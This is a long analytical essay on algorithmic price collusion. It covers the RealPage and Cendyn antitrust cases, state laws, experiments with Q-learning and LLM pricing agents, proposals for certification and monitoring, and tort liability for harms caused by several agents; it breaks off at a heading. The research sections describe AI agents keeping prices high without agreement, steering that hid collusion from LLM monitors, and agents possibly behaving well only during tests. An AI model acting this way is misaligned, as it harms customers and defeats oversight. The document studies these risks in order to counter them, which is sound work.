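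The government alleged two kinds of agreement, one to share confidential data and one to use software that aligned rents. It also had more ordinary evidence. Competing landlords had discussed pricing strategies at meetings RealPage hosted, and both RealPage and its customers had spoken of a rising tide lifting all ships.

RealPage agreed to a settlement on 24 November 2025, so the court never decided whether these allegations were true. The main terms are:

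- When the software recommends a rent, it can generally use only public data and the owner's own confidential data.
- RealPage can train its models on other landlords' confidential data only if the data are at least 12 months old and do not come from active leases.
- Its three existing models cannot distinguish areas smaller than a state. Future models trained on confidential data cannot distinguish areas smaller than the whole country.
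- Limits on price changes must be the same in both directions, and each landlord must choose its own limits.
- RealPage cannot obstruct landlords who reject a recommendation or reward those who accept one.
- RealPage must stop surveying landlords for confidential data and stop hosting discussions of pricing strategy.
- A monitor will check compliance for three years, and the government can inspect the code.

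One exception lets the software use confidential data from another owner's building when a building has less than two years of records, if its own owner has no comparable property and the other building is in a different metropolitan area. The government allowed this so that small and new landlords could still use the software.

RealPage's settlement with the Justice Department includes no financial penalty and no finding of wrongdoing (Baker McKenzie, 2025). Gail Slater, who then headed the Antitrust Division, called it "as good as any relief we would get" (Reuters, *Realpage agrees to limit data collecting to settle DOJ rental price fixing*, 2025). RealPage has to remove the features at the centre of the case, so a critic quoted in Common Dreams' *'Terrible for Renters'* overstates the problem in saying that the settlement gives algorithmic price-fixing a green light across the economy.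 But a company judging by this settlement alone would conclude that it might have to change its software and pay the government nothing. Most of the deterrence has to come from private lawsuits, which the settlement leaves open. Greystar, a defendant landlord, agreed in 2025 to pay $50 million to settle a class action by tenants.

On 6 July 2026 the Justice Department proposed a consent decree with Willow Bridge, the fourth of the six landlords to settle, after Cortland, Greystar and LivCor. Willow Bridge would have to stop using algorithms that base recommendations on competitors' sensitive data, stop sharing such data itself, and stay away from RealPage's meetings of competing landlords. If it used another company's pricing algorithm without the certification that the decree describes, it would have to accept a monitor. At that time the department still called its settlement with RealPage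 "proposed", although a judge had already made LivCor's final, according to Mealey's *Final Judgment Entered As To LivCor In Rental Market Software Antitrust Dispute* (2026). LivCor denied all wrongdoing in the Colorado Attorney General's *LivCor Consent Judgment* (2026), which settled the states' claims.

The government's case against RealPage ended in a settlement, so the court did not decide whether the per se rule applies to shared pricing software. Trial judges have disagreed. In December 2023 a judge in Nashville allowed tenants' claims against RealPage to proceed, but under the rule of reason. A year later a judge in Seattle held in *Duffy v. Yardi* that similar claims about another company's rent software could proceed under the per se rule.

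### Two courts and the same hotel software

Two federal appeals courts have now considered a single family of hotel-pricing programs, which Cendyn sells, and reached opposite results.

In *Gibson v. Cendyn Group, LLC*, which the Ninth Circuit decided in August 2025, guests sued hotels on the Las Vegas Strip. Each hotel gave Cendyn its confidential prices and occupancy, and Cendyn's software collected competitors' published prices. The guests did not allege that Cendyn used one hotel's confidential data to advise another. Hotels could reject the software's price recommendations, although Cendyn advertised that customers accepted them 90% of the time.

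The guests first claimed that the hotels had agreed among themselves to follow the software, but dropped that claim on appeal. Their remaining argument was that the hotels' separate licences with Cendyn had together raised prices. The judges accepted that a licence is an agreement, but these licences covered the supply of software and did not stop any hotel from cutting its rates. The judges compared Cendyn to a research firm that tells several hotels that guests like to sleep late. The hotels might all start charging for a later check-out, but they would still be competing for the same guests. The judges warned in a footnote that the analysis might change if the software shared confidential data between hotels.

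The American Antitrust Institute, an advocacy group, asked the full Ninth Circuit to rehear *Gibson*, and in April 2026 the Supreme Court declined to hear the case. *Gibson* was the only appellate ruling on the subject until 29 July 2026, when the Third Circuit revived *Cornish-Adebiyi*, a lawsuit by guests of Atlantic City casino hotels that used Cendyn's software. According to Arnold & Porter's *Leaving Las Vegas* (2026), the Third Circuit was the first federal appeals court to let algorithmic price-fixing claims survive a motion to dismiss.

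The Atlantic City guests did allege that the software combined the hotels' confidential data. They said each hotel continuously sent in its current prices and occupancy, knew that its competitors were doing the same, and received rates based on all of it. The software loaded those rates into the hotel's booking system automatically. Hotels could override a rate, but staff needed special permission, and Cendyn scored each hotel on how often it did so. The guests alleged that the hotels accepted 90% of the recommendations.

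The guests also said that the hotels' occupancy fell by 8% between 2017 and 2019 while their room revenue rose by about 22%, and that in 2022 the hotels rented 5% fewer rooms than in 2019 and charged 25% more for them. Casino hotels have an extra reason to fill their rooms, because guests gamble, so one would expect at least some of them to cut their rates. A former Cendyn executive had publicly advised hotels to avoid a "race to the bottom".

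The trial judge had dismissed the case partly because the hotels adopted the software over 14 years, which did not look like a coordinated decision. The Third Circuit replied that the guests were complaining about how the hotels used the software from 2018 onwards, regardless of when they had bought it. It also thought the trial judge had asked for too much detail about how the algorithm exchanged information, since the guests could not explain proprietary software before they had a chance to obtain documents about it.

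The judges seem to have gone too far in saying they could think of no explanation other than collusion for the hotels' confidence that rivals would not undercut them. The Ninth Circuit had pointed to an innocent possibility, that the software persuaded hotels to aim for profit instead of full rooms. Figures in a footnote to the Atlantic City ruling also show that rooms' share of industry revenue rose from about 11% in 2017 to 19% in 2019, while the casino share fell from 72% to 55%. If rooms had become a more important source of income, hotels had less reason to sell them cheaply. At this stage, though, the guests needed only a plausible claim. The court had to assume that their factual allegations were true, but the guests still have to prove them.

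The judges borrowed a test from Maureen Ohlhausen, a former acting chair of the Federal Trade Commission. Under it, if a man named Bob may not collect confidential pricing information from every competitor and then tell them all what to charge, an algorithm probably may not do so either. The International Center for Law & Economics, which supported the hotels, asked whether petrol stations would break the law if they all used the same pricing formulas in Excel. The judges answered that a spreadsheet does not collect each station's confidential information and use it to advise the others.

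The law firm A&O Shearman attributes the difference between the two rulings to whether the guests plausibly alleged that the software mixed rivals' private data. The abandoned claim matters just as much. The Ninth Circuit said that competing hotels would "undoubtedly" break the law if they agreed to follow Cendyn's recommendations, but it did not decide whether they had, because the guests were no longer pursuing that claim.

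### Changing only the data

Suppose ten hotels in a resort town use the same pricing program. In one version, the program uses each hotel's confidential bookings to advise the other nine. In the other, it uses only rates anyone can find online and the bookings of the hotel it is advising.

Pooling confidential booking data makes coordination easier. A hotel's published rate of $300 does not show whether the hotel is full or nearly empty, so a rival may cut its own rate to be safe. A program with every hotel's bookings can identify when a cut is unnecessary. But better forecasts can increase competition. The Third Circuit cites research by Miklós-Thal and Tucker, who found that better forecasts make it more tempting to undercut rivals when demand is high.

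The confidential data matter even more as evidence. A hotel would not normally help its rivals by revealing its bookings, so if it does, it probably expects something in return. If all ten managers know that the program works this way, a court can infer that they have an understanding. A court can infer very little from a hotel reading public prices, because the hotel has revealed nothing to its rivals.

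Even so, confidential data are neither necessary nor sufficient for price-fixing. The poster sellers used public prices and still broke the law. The Ninth Circuit likewise recalled an older case in which Plymouth car dealers had circulated a price list. The list bound nobody, but it was illegal because the dealers had agreed to use it as a starting point. The American position is roughly this:

| Data in the shared program | Hotels agree to follow its prices | Each hotel decides for itself |
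|---|---|---|
| Rivals' confidential data | Illegal per se | Rule of reason for the data exchange, which is also evidence of an agreement |
| Public data and the hotel's own data | Illegal per se | Lawful under *Gibson* |

Critics of *Gibson* worry about the case in the bottom right cell. If all ten hotels accept nearly every recommendation, guests could pay much the same as they would under a cartel. The RealPage settlement leaves this possibility open too, because it allows the software to use competitors' public rents.

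At least three states have passed laws on shared pricing algorithms. California's AB 325, in force since January 2026, covers software that two or more people use and that draws on competitors' data to influence prices, whether or not the data are confidential. It forbids using such software as part of an agreement to restrain trade, which was already illegal. It also forbids coercing anyone into adopting the software's recommended price. A supplier that punished hotels for overriding its rates might break the second rule even if the hotels had no agreement. The law also makes it easier to sue under California's antitrust statute, because plaintiffs no longer have to allege facts that tend to rule out independent action. But AB 325 would not make it illegal for ten hotels to each freely choose to follow a program that used public data.

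New York's law, in force since December 2025, is stricter but applies only to residential rents. It forbids landlords from knowingly or recklessly setting rents on the recommendation of software that collects and analyses information from two or more owners or managers. Tenants therefore do not have to show that landlords had an understanding with one another. RealPage sued to block the law in November 2025, arguing that recommending a rent is speech protected by the First Amendment. It objected in particular that the law covers recommendations based on public data. RealPage had already challenged a similar ordinance in Berkeley, California, on free-speech grounds. Connecticut's HB 8002, in force since January 2026, restricts rent-setting software that uses competitors' nonpublic data. A law limited to nonpublic data is probably easier to defend, but it does not cover the case in the bottom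 right cell of the table.

### The threat of prison

In *Old Crime, New Code* (May 2026), Daniel Glad, the Justice Department official in charge of criminal antitrust enforcement, warned that the department could prosecute people who collude through algorithms. He said the civil settlement with RealPage did not mean such conduct was beyond the criminal law. If competitors use software on the understanding that it will draw on their confidential data to set each other's prices, the per se rule can apply and they can face criminal charges.

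Glad extended this to large language models. If two competitors gave confidential data to the same model and followed its price recommendations, he would ask what the model did with the data and whether each firm understood that its data would shape the advice the other received. He observed that most AI providers train on users' inputs by default. That is a weaker basis for finding a conspiracy than it may seem, because the leading providers have generally excluded business customers' data from training unless the customer agrees. Two firms that happen to use the same chatbot would not ordinarily expect it to share their confidential data.

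Glad said that intent depends on what people knew when they chose to contribute to a system and rely on it, regardless of who wrote the code. The government does not have to prove that they knew they were committing a crime, so a lawyer's approval is no defence.

He expects software to make cartels easier to catch, because automated bids, queries and setting changes all leave records. More people also know how the system works, including engineers and sales staff who could report it. In January 2026 the department paid its first antitrust whistleblower reward, $1 million, in a case about rigged online auctions of used cars. He is probably right about the records, but a log of what a program did will not show what a hotel manager believed about the other hotels. Prosecutors will still need emails, marketing material or a witness to show that, and they must prove the agreement beyond reasonable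 doubt.

The department has taken a broad view of the per se rule for some time. Sheppard Mullin's *Collusion By Code* (2026) describes the department's court statements from November 2023 and March 2025, under two administrations, arguing that the rule can cover a shared algorithm that only recommends prices. When Glad spoke, he cited the Atlantic City case as one example of claims that had failed. The Third Circuit's ruling two months later supports his position, although it found only that a civil complaint was plausible, which is far short of a criminal conviction.

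### Which cartels the law already reaches

Existing law can deal with competitors who agree on prices and use software to carry out the agreement, however sophisticated the software is. It can also reach competitors who never speak to each other but knowingly join a common scheme through a supplier. The European rule makes this easier to prove when the supplier has announced the scheme, as Eturas did. In the United States, the most promising cases are those like Atlantic City, if the guests can prove that the hotels knowingly pooled confidential data and followed the resulting prices. Enforcement doesn't depend on new safeguards being built into the software beforehand, because investigators can demand the code and the emails, and a court can order the supplier to change its product, as the RealPage settlement requires.

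Outside New York's rental market, it is much harder for the law to reach firms that each decide independently to follow a pricing program that uses public data. It is also much harder to address pricing programs that learn to keep prices high without being told to, because there may be no understanding between people for an investigator to find.

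## Prices that algorithms raise without an agreement

Two pricing programs can keep prices high without any agreement between their owners if each responds to the other's price cuts by cutting its own price. This is tacit collusion, in which competitors hold prices above the competitive level by reacting to one another. The US Supreme Court acknowledged in 1993 that firms do this and that it is not in itself unlawful. The owners of two petrol stations across the road from each other have always been able to do it. Many economists doubted that independent sellers could keep it up for long without talking, but software may make that possible.

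### How programs learn to punish a price cut

Suppose two shops each earn $180 a week while both charge a high price, and $100 a week when both charge a competitive one. A shop that undercuts the other takes many of its customers and earns $260 for one week. If the rival then cuts its own price for good, the first shop has gained $80 once and loses $80 in every later week. Let δ be what a dollar of next week's profit is worth to the shop today. Undercutting does not pay if

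80 ≤ 80 × δ ÷ (1 − δ)

which is true whenever δ is at least 0.5. Most shops value next week's dollar at nearly a dollar, so the threat is easily strong enough. Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, use a model of this kind, in which each seller charges the high price until somebody deviates and the competitive price ever after.

The model explains why punishment works, but a program still has to discover it. One older method is Q-learning, in which the program keeps a table with an entry for every combination of last week's prices and a price it could charge now. Each entry estimates the long-run profit from charging that price. At first the estimates are arbitrary and the program tries prices at random. After each week it adjusts the entry it used towards the profit it earned plus the discounted value of the best entry for the new situation. Neither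 program is instructed to punish undercutting, but a program whose rival has just undercut it sells little if it keeps its price high, so it learns to cut its price. The rival learns that undercutting brings one good week and then several poor ones.

In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (2020), the study that most later experiments build on, Emilio Calvano and colleagues let independent Q-learning programs compete in a standard market simulation. The programs consistently learned to charge more than the competitive price without communicating. If one program cut its price, the other cut too, and then both gradually returned to the high price. The result held when the researchers varied costs, demand and the number of firms.

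Calvano and colleagues measured the outcome with an index:

profit index = (observed profit − competitive profit) ÷ (monopoly profit − competitive profit)

Competitive profit is what a firm earns when no firm could do better by changing its price alone. Monopoly profit is what it earns when all the firms set prices jointly to make as much as possible. The index measures where actual profit falls between the two, from 0 for ordinary competition to 1 for a perfect cartel. If two shops earn $180 each, and would earn $100 each under competition and $200 each by setting prices jointly, their index is (180 − 100) ÷ (200 − 100), or 0.8.

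Few firms would want to run their business this way, because such programs often need long training and competitors may exploit them in the meantime (*Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*, 2026). Learning programs also don't always end up with high prices. In *How language model agents reshape price competition*, Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026) paired seven standard learning methods in a simulated market where the cheapest seller takes every customer. Of the 21 pairings that did not include a method called UCB, 20 ended near the competitive price. But when neither program could use its rival's prices to work out what it would have earned at other prices, the typical pairing needed about 600,000 rounds to get there, or about 68 years for a shop that changes its prices every hour.

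### What happened at German petrol stations

The best evidence from a real market is still the study by Assad and colleagues of German petrol stations, where margins rose after stations adopted pricing software. Keppo and colleagues point out that margins rose only where all the local competitors had adopted it. If the software had merely helped stations forecast demand, a station that adopted it alone should have gained too.

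Assad and colleagues could not observe which stations had bought the software, so they inferred it from abrupt changes in how a station set its prices. They also had no access to the code, so they could not tell whether the programs had learned to punish price cuts or a person had configured them to match a nearby station's prices. Drivers would pay the same either way, but an order to change the software would have to require different changes.

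### Experiments with language models

Language models are trained on text about shops and price wars, so they can set prices without years of practice. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024), Sara Fish, Yannai Gonczarowski and Ran Shorrer gave agents based on GPT-4 a history of recent prices and sales, somewhere to keep notes, and an instruction to maximise profit. The agents kept prices above the competitive level. They did so under different wordings of the instructions, though the wording affected how high prices went. Weaker models had trouble keeping prices above the competitive level.

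*Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* repeated the test with a small, freely available version of DeepSeek-R1, which reasons in writing before it answers. In each of 20 runs, two copies competed for 300 rounds. Each unit cost $1 to make, the competitive price was $1.47 and the monopoly price was $1.93. The agents started near the competitive price and were told only to maximise long-run profit. They averaged $1.67, for an index of 0.44. Telling them to collude raised the index only to 0.61. The much stronger GPT-5.4 averaged $1.55, for an index of 0.20 with a margin of error of 0.16, so greater capability did not lead to more collusion in this test.

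In these experiments the sellers were copies of each other. Keppo and colleagues varied the sellers, using larger versions of DeepSeek-R1. They made an agent patient or short-sighted by instructing it to maximise profit over a longer or shorter period.

| Sellers in the market | Price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two patient language models | 22% |
| One patient, one short-sighted | 10% |
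| One with more data on rivals' past prices than the other | 7% |
| A patient language model and a Q-learning program that keeps learning | 8% |
| A larger and a smaller language model, both patient | 21% |
| Three patient language models | 36% |
| Four patient language models | 11% |
| Five patient language models | 3% |

Most differences between sellers pushed prices down, but a difference in model size did not. The larger model set a high price and the smaller one followed. The jump with three sellers is odd because more competitors should make collusion harder, though three sellers did take longer to settle than two. With five sellers, lasting collusion never appeared during the experiment.

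Bichler and colleagues found that how a firm connects a model to its shop can matter as much as which model it chooses. Agents that set a new price every round, after seeing all past prices including their rival's, kept prices high against copies of themselves, even in the winner-takes-all market where most standard methods compete prices down to cost. Other agents received only a summary of their own results and revised their pricing every 25 rounds. Against copies of themselves, these agents moved towards the competitive price. A firm might choose the second arrangement just because it is cheaper to run, and its customers would benefit even though the firm did not intend it.

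### From the laboratory to real markets

*Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* found that adding random swings of up to 50% to each seller's demand left the index at about 0.46. This partly answers sceptics, who say that small, simple simulations encourage collusion because they leave out the unpredictable demand, new competitors and differing costs that real sellers face. The paper also argues that simulations probably understate the problem, because real markets have seasons, familiar rivals and steady customers, which make coordination easier.

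Stable demand may well help, but the results of Keppo and colleagues are hard to reconcile with the larger claim. When they added differences in patience, data or software that real firms would have, prices fell at least halfway back to the competitive level. Nobody can yet check this against sales records. Delta Air Lines says it uses generative AI to set some of its domestic fares, but Keppo and colleagues judged in January 2026 that such uses were too recent to have produced public data on any scale. For now, the experiments give most reason to worry about markets with two or three sellers who use similar systems and can see each other's prices.

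### Judging prices by their effects

A legislature could drop the requirement of an agreement and forbid prices that are too high for a competitive market, but regulators would struggle to identify those prices. An experimenter can calculate the competitive price because they wrote the demand formula, which a regulator looking at ten hotels doesn't have. *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* acknowledges that nobody can measure excess profits this way in a real market. Prices may also be high because there is room for only two hotels, in which case a fine would punish firms that had done nothing unusual.

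Even where someone can calculate it, the profit index can mislead, because it can fall while prices rise. When the DeepSeek agents were instructed to avoid collusion, their index fell from 0.44 to 0.19, but their average price rose from $1.67 to $1.90. When the instruction also included Wikipedia's description of a cartel, the index fell to 0.01 and the price reached $2.07, which is more than a monopolist would charge. The agents priced so badly that they earned less while charging their customers more. Any test based on effects therefore has to measure prices as well as profits.

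Judging the pricing program instead of the market would be more workable. A court can order a firm to remove a feature from its software, as in the RealPage settlement. This avoids Donald Turner's objection that a court could not sensibly order a petrol station owner to ignore the station across the road. In 2018 the economist Joseph Harrington suggested that authorities could examine a pricing program by interpreting how it works or by simulating how it behaves.

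### Auditing the reasoning and certifying the behaviour

Reasoning models write out their thoughts before choosing a price, but an auditor who checks only whether that reasoning is honest can miss prices above the competitive level. *Faithful yet Collusive* (Lee and Park, 2026) compared nine language models in markets with two and three sellers. The most collusive model reported its cooperative aim accurately, though its written reasoning was a poor guide to how it reached its decisions. The model whose reasoning was the best guide still charged more than the competitive price.

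*Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* tested steering, a technique that directly adjusts a model's internal calculations while it writes. Steering DeepSeek-R1 moved the index anywhere from 0.01 to 0.78. A second language model then read the written reasoning and estimated the chance that the agent was colluding. Its average estimate stayed between 32% and 35% throughout, and a panel of seven models did no better. Few firms would tamper with a model like this, so the result is better evidence of what a determined firm could hide than of what happens in ordinary use. When the researchers simply told the agents to collude, the written reasoning partly revealed it, and the estimated chance of collusion rose from 34% to 42%.

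The alternative is to test what the agent does. Under the paper's proposal, a firm would need a certificate before it let a reasoning agent make market decisions. The designers of the test would have to:

- keep the test markets off the internet and replace them often, so that developers cannot train a model to pass;
- measure prices and profits, and fail an agent that avoids excess profit only by pricing irrationally;
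- pit the agent against copies of itself, known colluders and known competitors;
- cancel the certificate if the firm changes the agent's instructions, retrains it or alters its internals.

The experiments support the last two conditions, since an agent's prices depended on its competitors and on how its owner had set it up. Certification could therefore become expensive, because a shop that rewrites its instructions every month would need a new certificate each time. A certificate covering a model in all its uses would be cheaper, but it would miss the differences Bichler and colleagues found between two ways of connecting a model to the same market. They conclude that auditors have to examine the whole deployment as well as the model and its prompt.

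An agent might also detect the test and behave well only while it lasts, just as Volkswagen's diesel engines ran cleaner during emissions tests. The paper suggests looking inside the model for signs that it classifies the situation as a test, but does not try this.

Certification is useful only if agents can pass it, and the paper's results suggest that some could. Steering sellers in the competitive direction brought prices to $1.49, close to the competitive price of $1.47. The same method worked with three sellers and on most of the models tested from another family. But steering only one of three sellers had no statistically clear effect on prices. Certification would do little for customers if only conscientious firms obtained it, so it would probably have to be compulsory.

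### Rules enforced while the agents run

A regulator or an online marketplace could instead monitor agents as they trade and penalise them immediately. *Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, January 2026) tested this in a market where two firms chose how much to make of two products, and prices fell as total output rose. The experiment followed a 2024 study by Lin and colleagues in which each firm could make one product for $40 a unit and the other for $50. The language models in that study divided the market, each taking over the product it could make more cheaply.

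The new experiment used GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Each model played against a copy of itself and against each of the others, making six pairings. Agents saw up to 30 rounds of market history and kept notes, but could not message each other. Each pairing played 15 times under each of three regimes, for 90 runs per regime.

In the **ungoverned** regime, the agents were instructed to maximise long-run profit. In the **constitutional** regime, the prompt also prohibited them from coordinating output, dividing up products or holding back production to raise prices. It included a warning that their decisions might be monitored, but agents that disobeyed faced no consequences.

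In the **institutional** regime, a separate program checked output and market shares in every round against fixed thresholds. A firm that crossed them first received a warning. If it continued, it paid fines of 35%, then 75%, then 100% of its profit for the round, with a minimum of $200. As a last resort, the program could suspend it from the market for several rounds. Two rounds without a violation earned a credit that reduced the penalty. Both firms received a notice each round with their current status and how to recover, and the program permanently logged every penalty.

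The researchers scored each run from 0 (no sign of collusion) to 4 (severe), according to how far the firms had specialised and what share of each product's sales went to one firm. The baseline was the output the firms would choose if they competed independently.

| | Ungoverned | Constitutional | Institutional |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |
| Runs with a severe score | 50% | 44.4% | 5.6% |
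| Average total profit | $79,829 | $76,711 | $66,815 |

The written prohibition had almost no effect on average, and its effects varied between pairings. Grok-4 Fast's score against its own copy improved from 3.20 to 2.40, but GPT-5 Mini's got worse, from 2.93 to 3.60. The monitored sanctions lowered the score in all six pairings but did not stop the conduct entirely. The program imposed 427 fines and 12 suspensions, and agents received a warning or penalty in 81 of the 90 runs.

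Written prohibitions sometimes work. In the pricing experiment from *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements*, telling GPT-5.4 to avoid collusion brought its price down to the competitive $1.47. Keppo and colleagues also found that GPT-5 Mini responded to such an instruction, although a similar prohibition made that model's score worse in *Institutional AI*. A prohibition is easy to add to a prompt and worth including, but whether it works seems to depend on the model and the market, and the firm that writes the prompt can also delete it.

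The sanctions' success shows only that these agents respond to fines, not that customers paid less. The monitoring program penalised specialisation and concentrated sales, firms received notices to diversify, and the researchers then scored the runs on the same two measures. Profits also fell, but partly because of the fines themselves.

In Lin and colleagues' original study, an outcome that *Institutional AI* would score as severe collusion could have been cheaper for customers than competition. The price of each product was $100 minus half the total quantity, and each firm often settled at about 80 units of one product and 5 of the other. If the two firms favored opposite products, together they made 85 units of each, and the price was $57.50. If they had competed independently, they would have made about 73 units of each, and the price would have been $63.33.

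The size of the fine probably matters a lot. *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* also tested fines, set by another copy of the language model that was told to intervene as little as possible. The fines came to about 4% of profit, and the index fell only from 0.44 to 0.39. With three sellers, it rose from 0.15 to 0.31. The two experiments used different markets, so the comparison is rough, but a firm that gains 20% by colluding has no reason to stop because of a 4% fine.

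### What cartel enforcement can teach

*Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI* (Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid, 2026) reviews the methods authorities use against human cartels and proposes a counterpart to each for AI agents.

| Method | Use against people | Proposed use with AI agents |
|---|---|---|
| Sanctions | The EU fined truck makers €2.93 billion in 2016 | Penalties during training, loss of tools, exclusion from a platform |
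| Leniency | The truck maker MAN revealed that cartel and avoided a fine of about €1.2 billion | Immunity for the first agent that breaks ranks and hands over its logs |
| Monitoring | Regulators screen electricity bids for suspicious patterns | Full logs, dedicated monitoring agents, random audits |
| Market design | Sealed bids; shipping lines had to stop announcing future price rises | Delayed or aggregated data on rivals, a mix of different models |
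| Governance | Outside observers attend procurement meetings | Staged release, independent auditors, a human with an off switch |

A 2023 proposal by Banerjee adapts leniency to pricing programs by rewarding the price cut itself. Leniency usually depends on a guilty party that knows what it has done and can confess, which doesn't describe a program that has learned to match price cuts. In the example of the two shops, retaliation by the rival brings the undercutting shop's earnings down to $100 a week. If the marketplace promised to top them back up to $180 whenever a rival retaliated, a shop would always earn more by undercutting. Both shops would then want to cut first, and prices would fall without the marketplace having to pay anyone. However, the shops might take turns cutting and retaliating to collect the money.

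Sanctions are hard to apply to software because a developer can change a banned model slightly and release it under a new name. Idowu and colleagues treat this as an unsolved problem. A regulator can still fine an ordinary shop or hotel that profits from the high price, whichever model set it. The problem is more serious on open networks where nobody knows who owns an agent.

Some forms of market design have the best experimental support. In Keppo and colleagues' experiment, limiting one seller's data on rival prices cut the excess from 22% to 7%. But customers on a public website need to see those prices to compare offers, and it is difficult to hide them only from rivals. Idowu and colleagues also recommend mixing models from different providers. Keppo and colleagues found that pairing a language model with a Q-learning program prevented lasting collusion, but in *Institutional AI*, pairs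 of models from different companies scored about as badly as pairs of identical models. Buying from different AI companies may not be enough if all their models have learned about pricing from similar text.

### Telling collusion from ordinary adaptation

Two petrol stations may raise their prices on the same morning because the wholesale price went up, or because both have pricing software that uses the same weather forecast. Similar models trained on similar data can also change prices at the same time without reacting to each other. A log of prices would look much the same in each case.

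An auditor with access to the programs can learn more by changing one thing at a time. Idowu and colleagues suggest replaying past decisions under altered conditions. If a station's program would have charged the same price without data on its rival's price, it was not reacting to the rival. An auditor could also enter a simulated market as a seller and cut its price. A program that matches the cut proves little, because any competitor might do the same. If the program drops far below the auditor's price and returns to the old level as soon as the auditor raises its price again, that looks much more like punishment for the cut.

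Unusually stable prices are a weaker clue. Bichler and colleagues observed pairs of agents in which one set a high price and the other regularly undercut it to win customers. Prices kept moving and one seller was always cheaper, which looks like competition, but both prices could stay above cost. They also found that two copies of UCB, the method left out of the count above, kept prices near the highest level allowed. UCB does not calculate how a price will affect its opponent's later choices, so a search for deliberate punishment could well miss these high prices. Bichler and colleagues avoid the word "collusion" because of its legal implications.

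Some cooperation between competitors is good for everyone. If the agents of two delivery firms arrange to share a half-empty van, the firms save money and so may their customers. Specialisation can help in the same way. In Lin and colleagues' market, each unit costs $10 less to produce when the right firm makes it. A regulator who punishes every sign of coordination would also discourage these beneficial kinds. Regulators can use market shares and matching behaviour to decide where to look, but before they intervene they should have evidence that customers are paying more or getting less than they otherwise would.

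### The case for leaving tacit collusion lawful

Firms are supposed to react to their competitors' prices. When a shop matches a rival's discount, its customers benefit. A ban on such reactions would prohibit that discount as well as tacit cartels, and a firm unsure what was legal might leave its prices unchanged. Defenders of the current law add that it would be unfair to forbid a program to do what a human manager may legally do. Some evidence also supports them. In the laboratory, collusion often weakened when sellers differed from one another or when there were five of them, and in a real market high prices may attract new competitors.

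*Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* replies that the law tolerates tacit collusion only because it is rare and difficult among people, and that AI removes the difficulty. This does not fully answer Turner, whose objection was about what a court could order. The paper proposes that the law presume a firm using a reasoning agent intends to collude, unless the firm can show from the agent's behaviour that it does not undermine competition. Such a strong presumption is hard to defend, because GPT-5.4 priced competitively after a one-sentence instruction.

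Governments can still act if the conduct remains lawful. They can block mergers that would leave only two or three sellers, restrict the exchange of data that makes coordination easier, and demand access to pricing software where margins rise after every local competitor adopts it. If an audit then finds that a program keeps prices up by punishing competitors' price cuts, an order to change the program would be enough to protect customers, and the firm need not pay damages for something its managers neither planned nor knew about. However, such an order would not deter other firms, and a firm could keep what it had earned before the audit.

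## Liability when several AI systems cause one harm

Tort law can apply even when the firms involved had no agreement with each other. The owner of a flooded factory can sue three companies that had no contact with each other, and can win without showing that any of them intended harm. But the owner has to show that each company helped cause the flood, which gets harder as more AI agents are involved.

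Suppose company A runs a reservoir and lets its AI agent decide when to release water. Before a storm, the agent uses an online marketplace to choose a forecasting agent, which belongs to company B. B's agent buys rainfall readings from an agent belonging to company C. C's agent leaves out half the readings. B's agent detects the gap but sends a confident forecast anyway. A's agent ignores the reservoir's own gauge, which shows the water rising. The reservoir overflows and does $9 million of damage to a factory downstream, whose owner has never dealt with any of the three firms.

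### What the factory owner has to prove

In a negligence claim, the owner must show that a firm owed it a duty of care, that the firm took less care than a reasonable firm would have, and that this lapse caused the damage. The damage must also have been foreseeable. *Liability for AI Agents* (Herbosch, 2025) explains that the firm need only have been able to foresee the general kind of harm. A reservoir operator can foresee a flood even if nobody could have predicted the sequence of errors that caused it. *Acting with AI* (Yao, 2026) accepts that general foreseeability helps to establish a duty, but argues that it does not settle how to divide the blame between several parties.

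In a product liability claim, the owner must show that an agent was defective when it left the seller's hands and that the defect caused the damage. A product has a manufacturing defect if it departs from its intended design, and the maker is then liable however careful it was. A design defect is harder to prove. Many American courts require the claimant to show that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the risk, and that without it the product was not reasonably safe. Others ask whether the product was as safe as an ordinary consumer would expect. A seller may also be liable for failing to warn of a foreseeable risk. One wrong forecast doesn't prove any of these defects, because even a well-built forecasting agent is sometimes wrong. An American court may also refuse to treat standalone software as a product.

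The owner's claim is stronger because the flood ruined machinery. Herbosch notes that American product liability does not cover purely economic harm, and American courts usually reject negligence claims by strangers who have lost only money. A café that lost its lunchtime trade because the factory closed would probably get nothing. These limits exclude many of the harms that software agents are most likely to cause, such as lost bookings and missed sales, unless the victim has a contract to rely on.

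### When removing one cause changes nothing

Courts normally test causation by asking whether the harm would have happened without the defendant's act. The claimant has to show only that it probably would not have. Under this test, each of the three firms in the reservoir case is a cause. The factory would have stayed dry if the readings had been complete, if the forecast had been honest, or if the agent had checked the gauge.

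The but-for test fails when either of two acts would have been enough to cause the harm. Suppose two firms' agents each open a different gate by mistake, and the water from either gate would have flooded the factory. Each firm can truthfully say that the factory would have flooded anyway, so the test, taken literally, would clear them both. A Minnesota court avoided this result in a 1920 case in which two fires merged before destroying a property. It allowed a jury to hold a railway liable if the railway's fire had been a substantial element in the damage.

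Liability is harder to establish when many small contributions combine to cause a harm. Suppose a hospital's booking server fails above 10,000 requests a second, and 1,000 agents with different owners each send it 15 a second. Together they send 15,000, so the server would still have failed if any one of them, or even 333 of them, had sent nothing. The *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, an influential summary of American case law, treats each contribution as a cause if all of them together were enough. But it also excuses a defendant whose contribution was trivial compared with the rest, and one part in a thousand probably is. The hospital could therefore recover nothing from the owners even if it proved exactly what happened.

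The hospital might do better to sue someone who contributed more to the harm. If all 1,000 agents used the same developer's software, and a fault in it made them repeat failed requests, the developer contributed the whole overload, so a claim against it would avoid the problem of small shares. If the agents came from many developers and each worked as intended, there would be nobody worth suing, and a limit on requests would have to come from a regulator or the hospital's own engineers.

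### Who pays when one firm is missing

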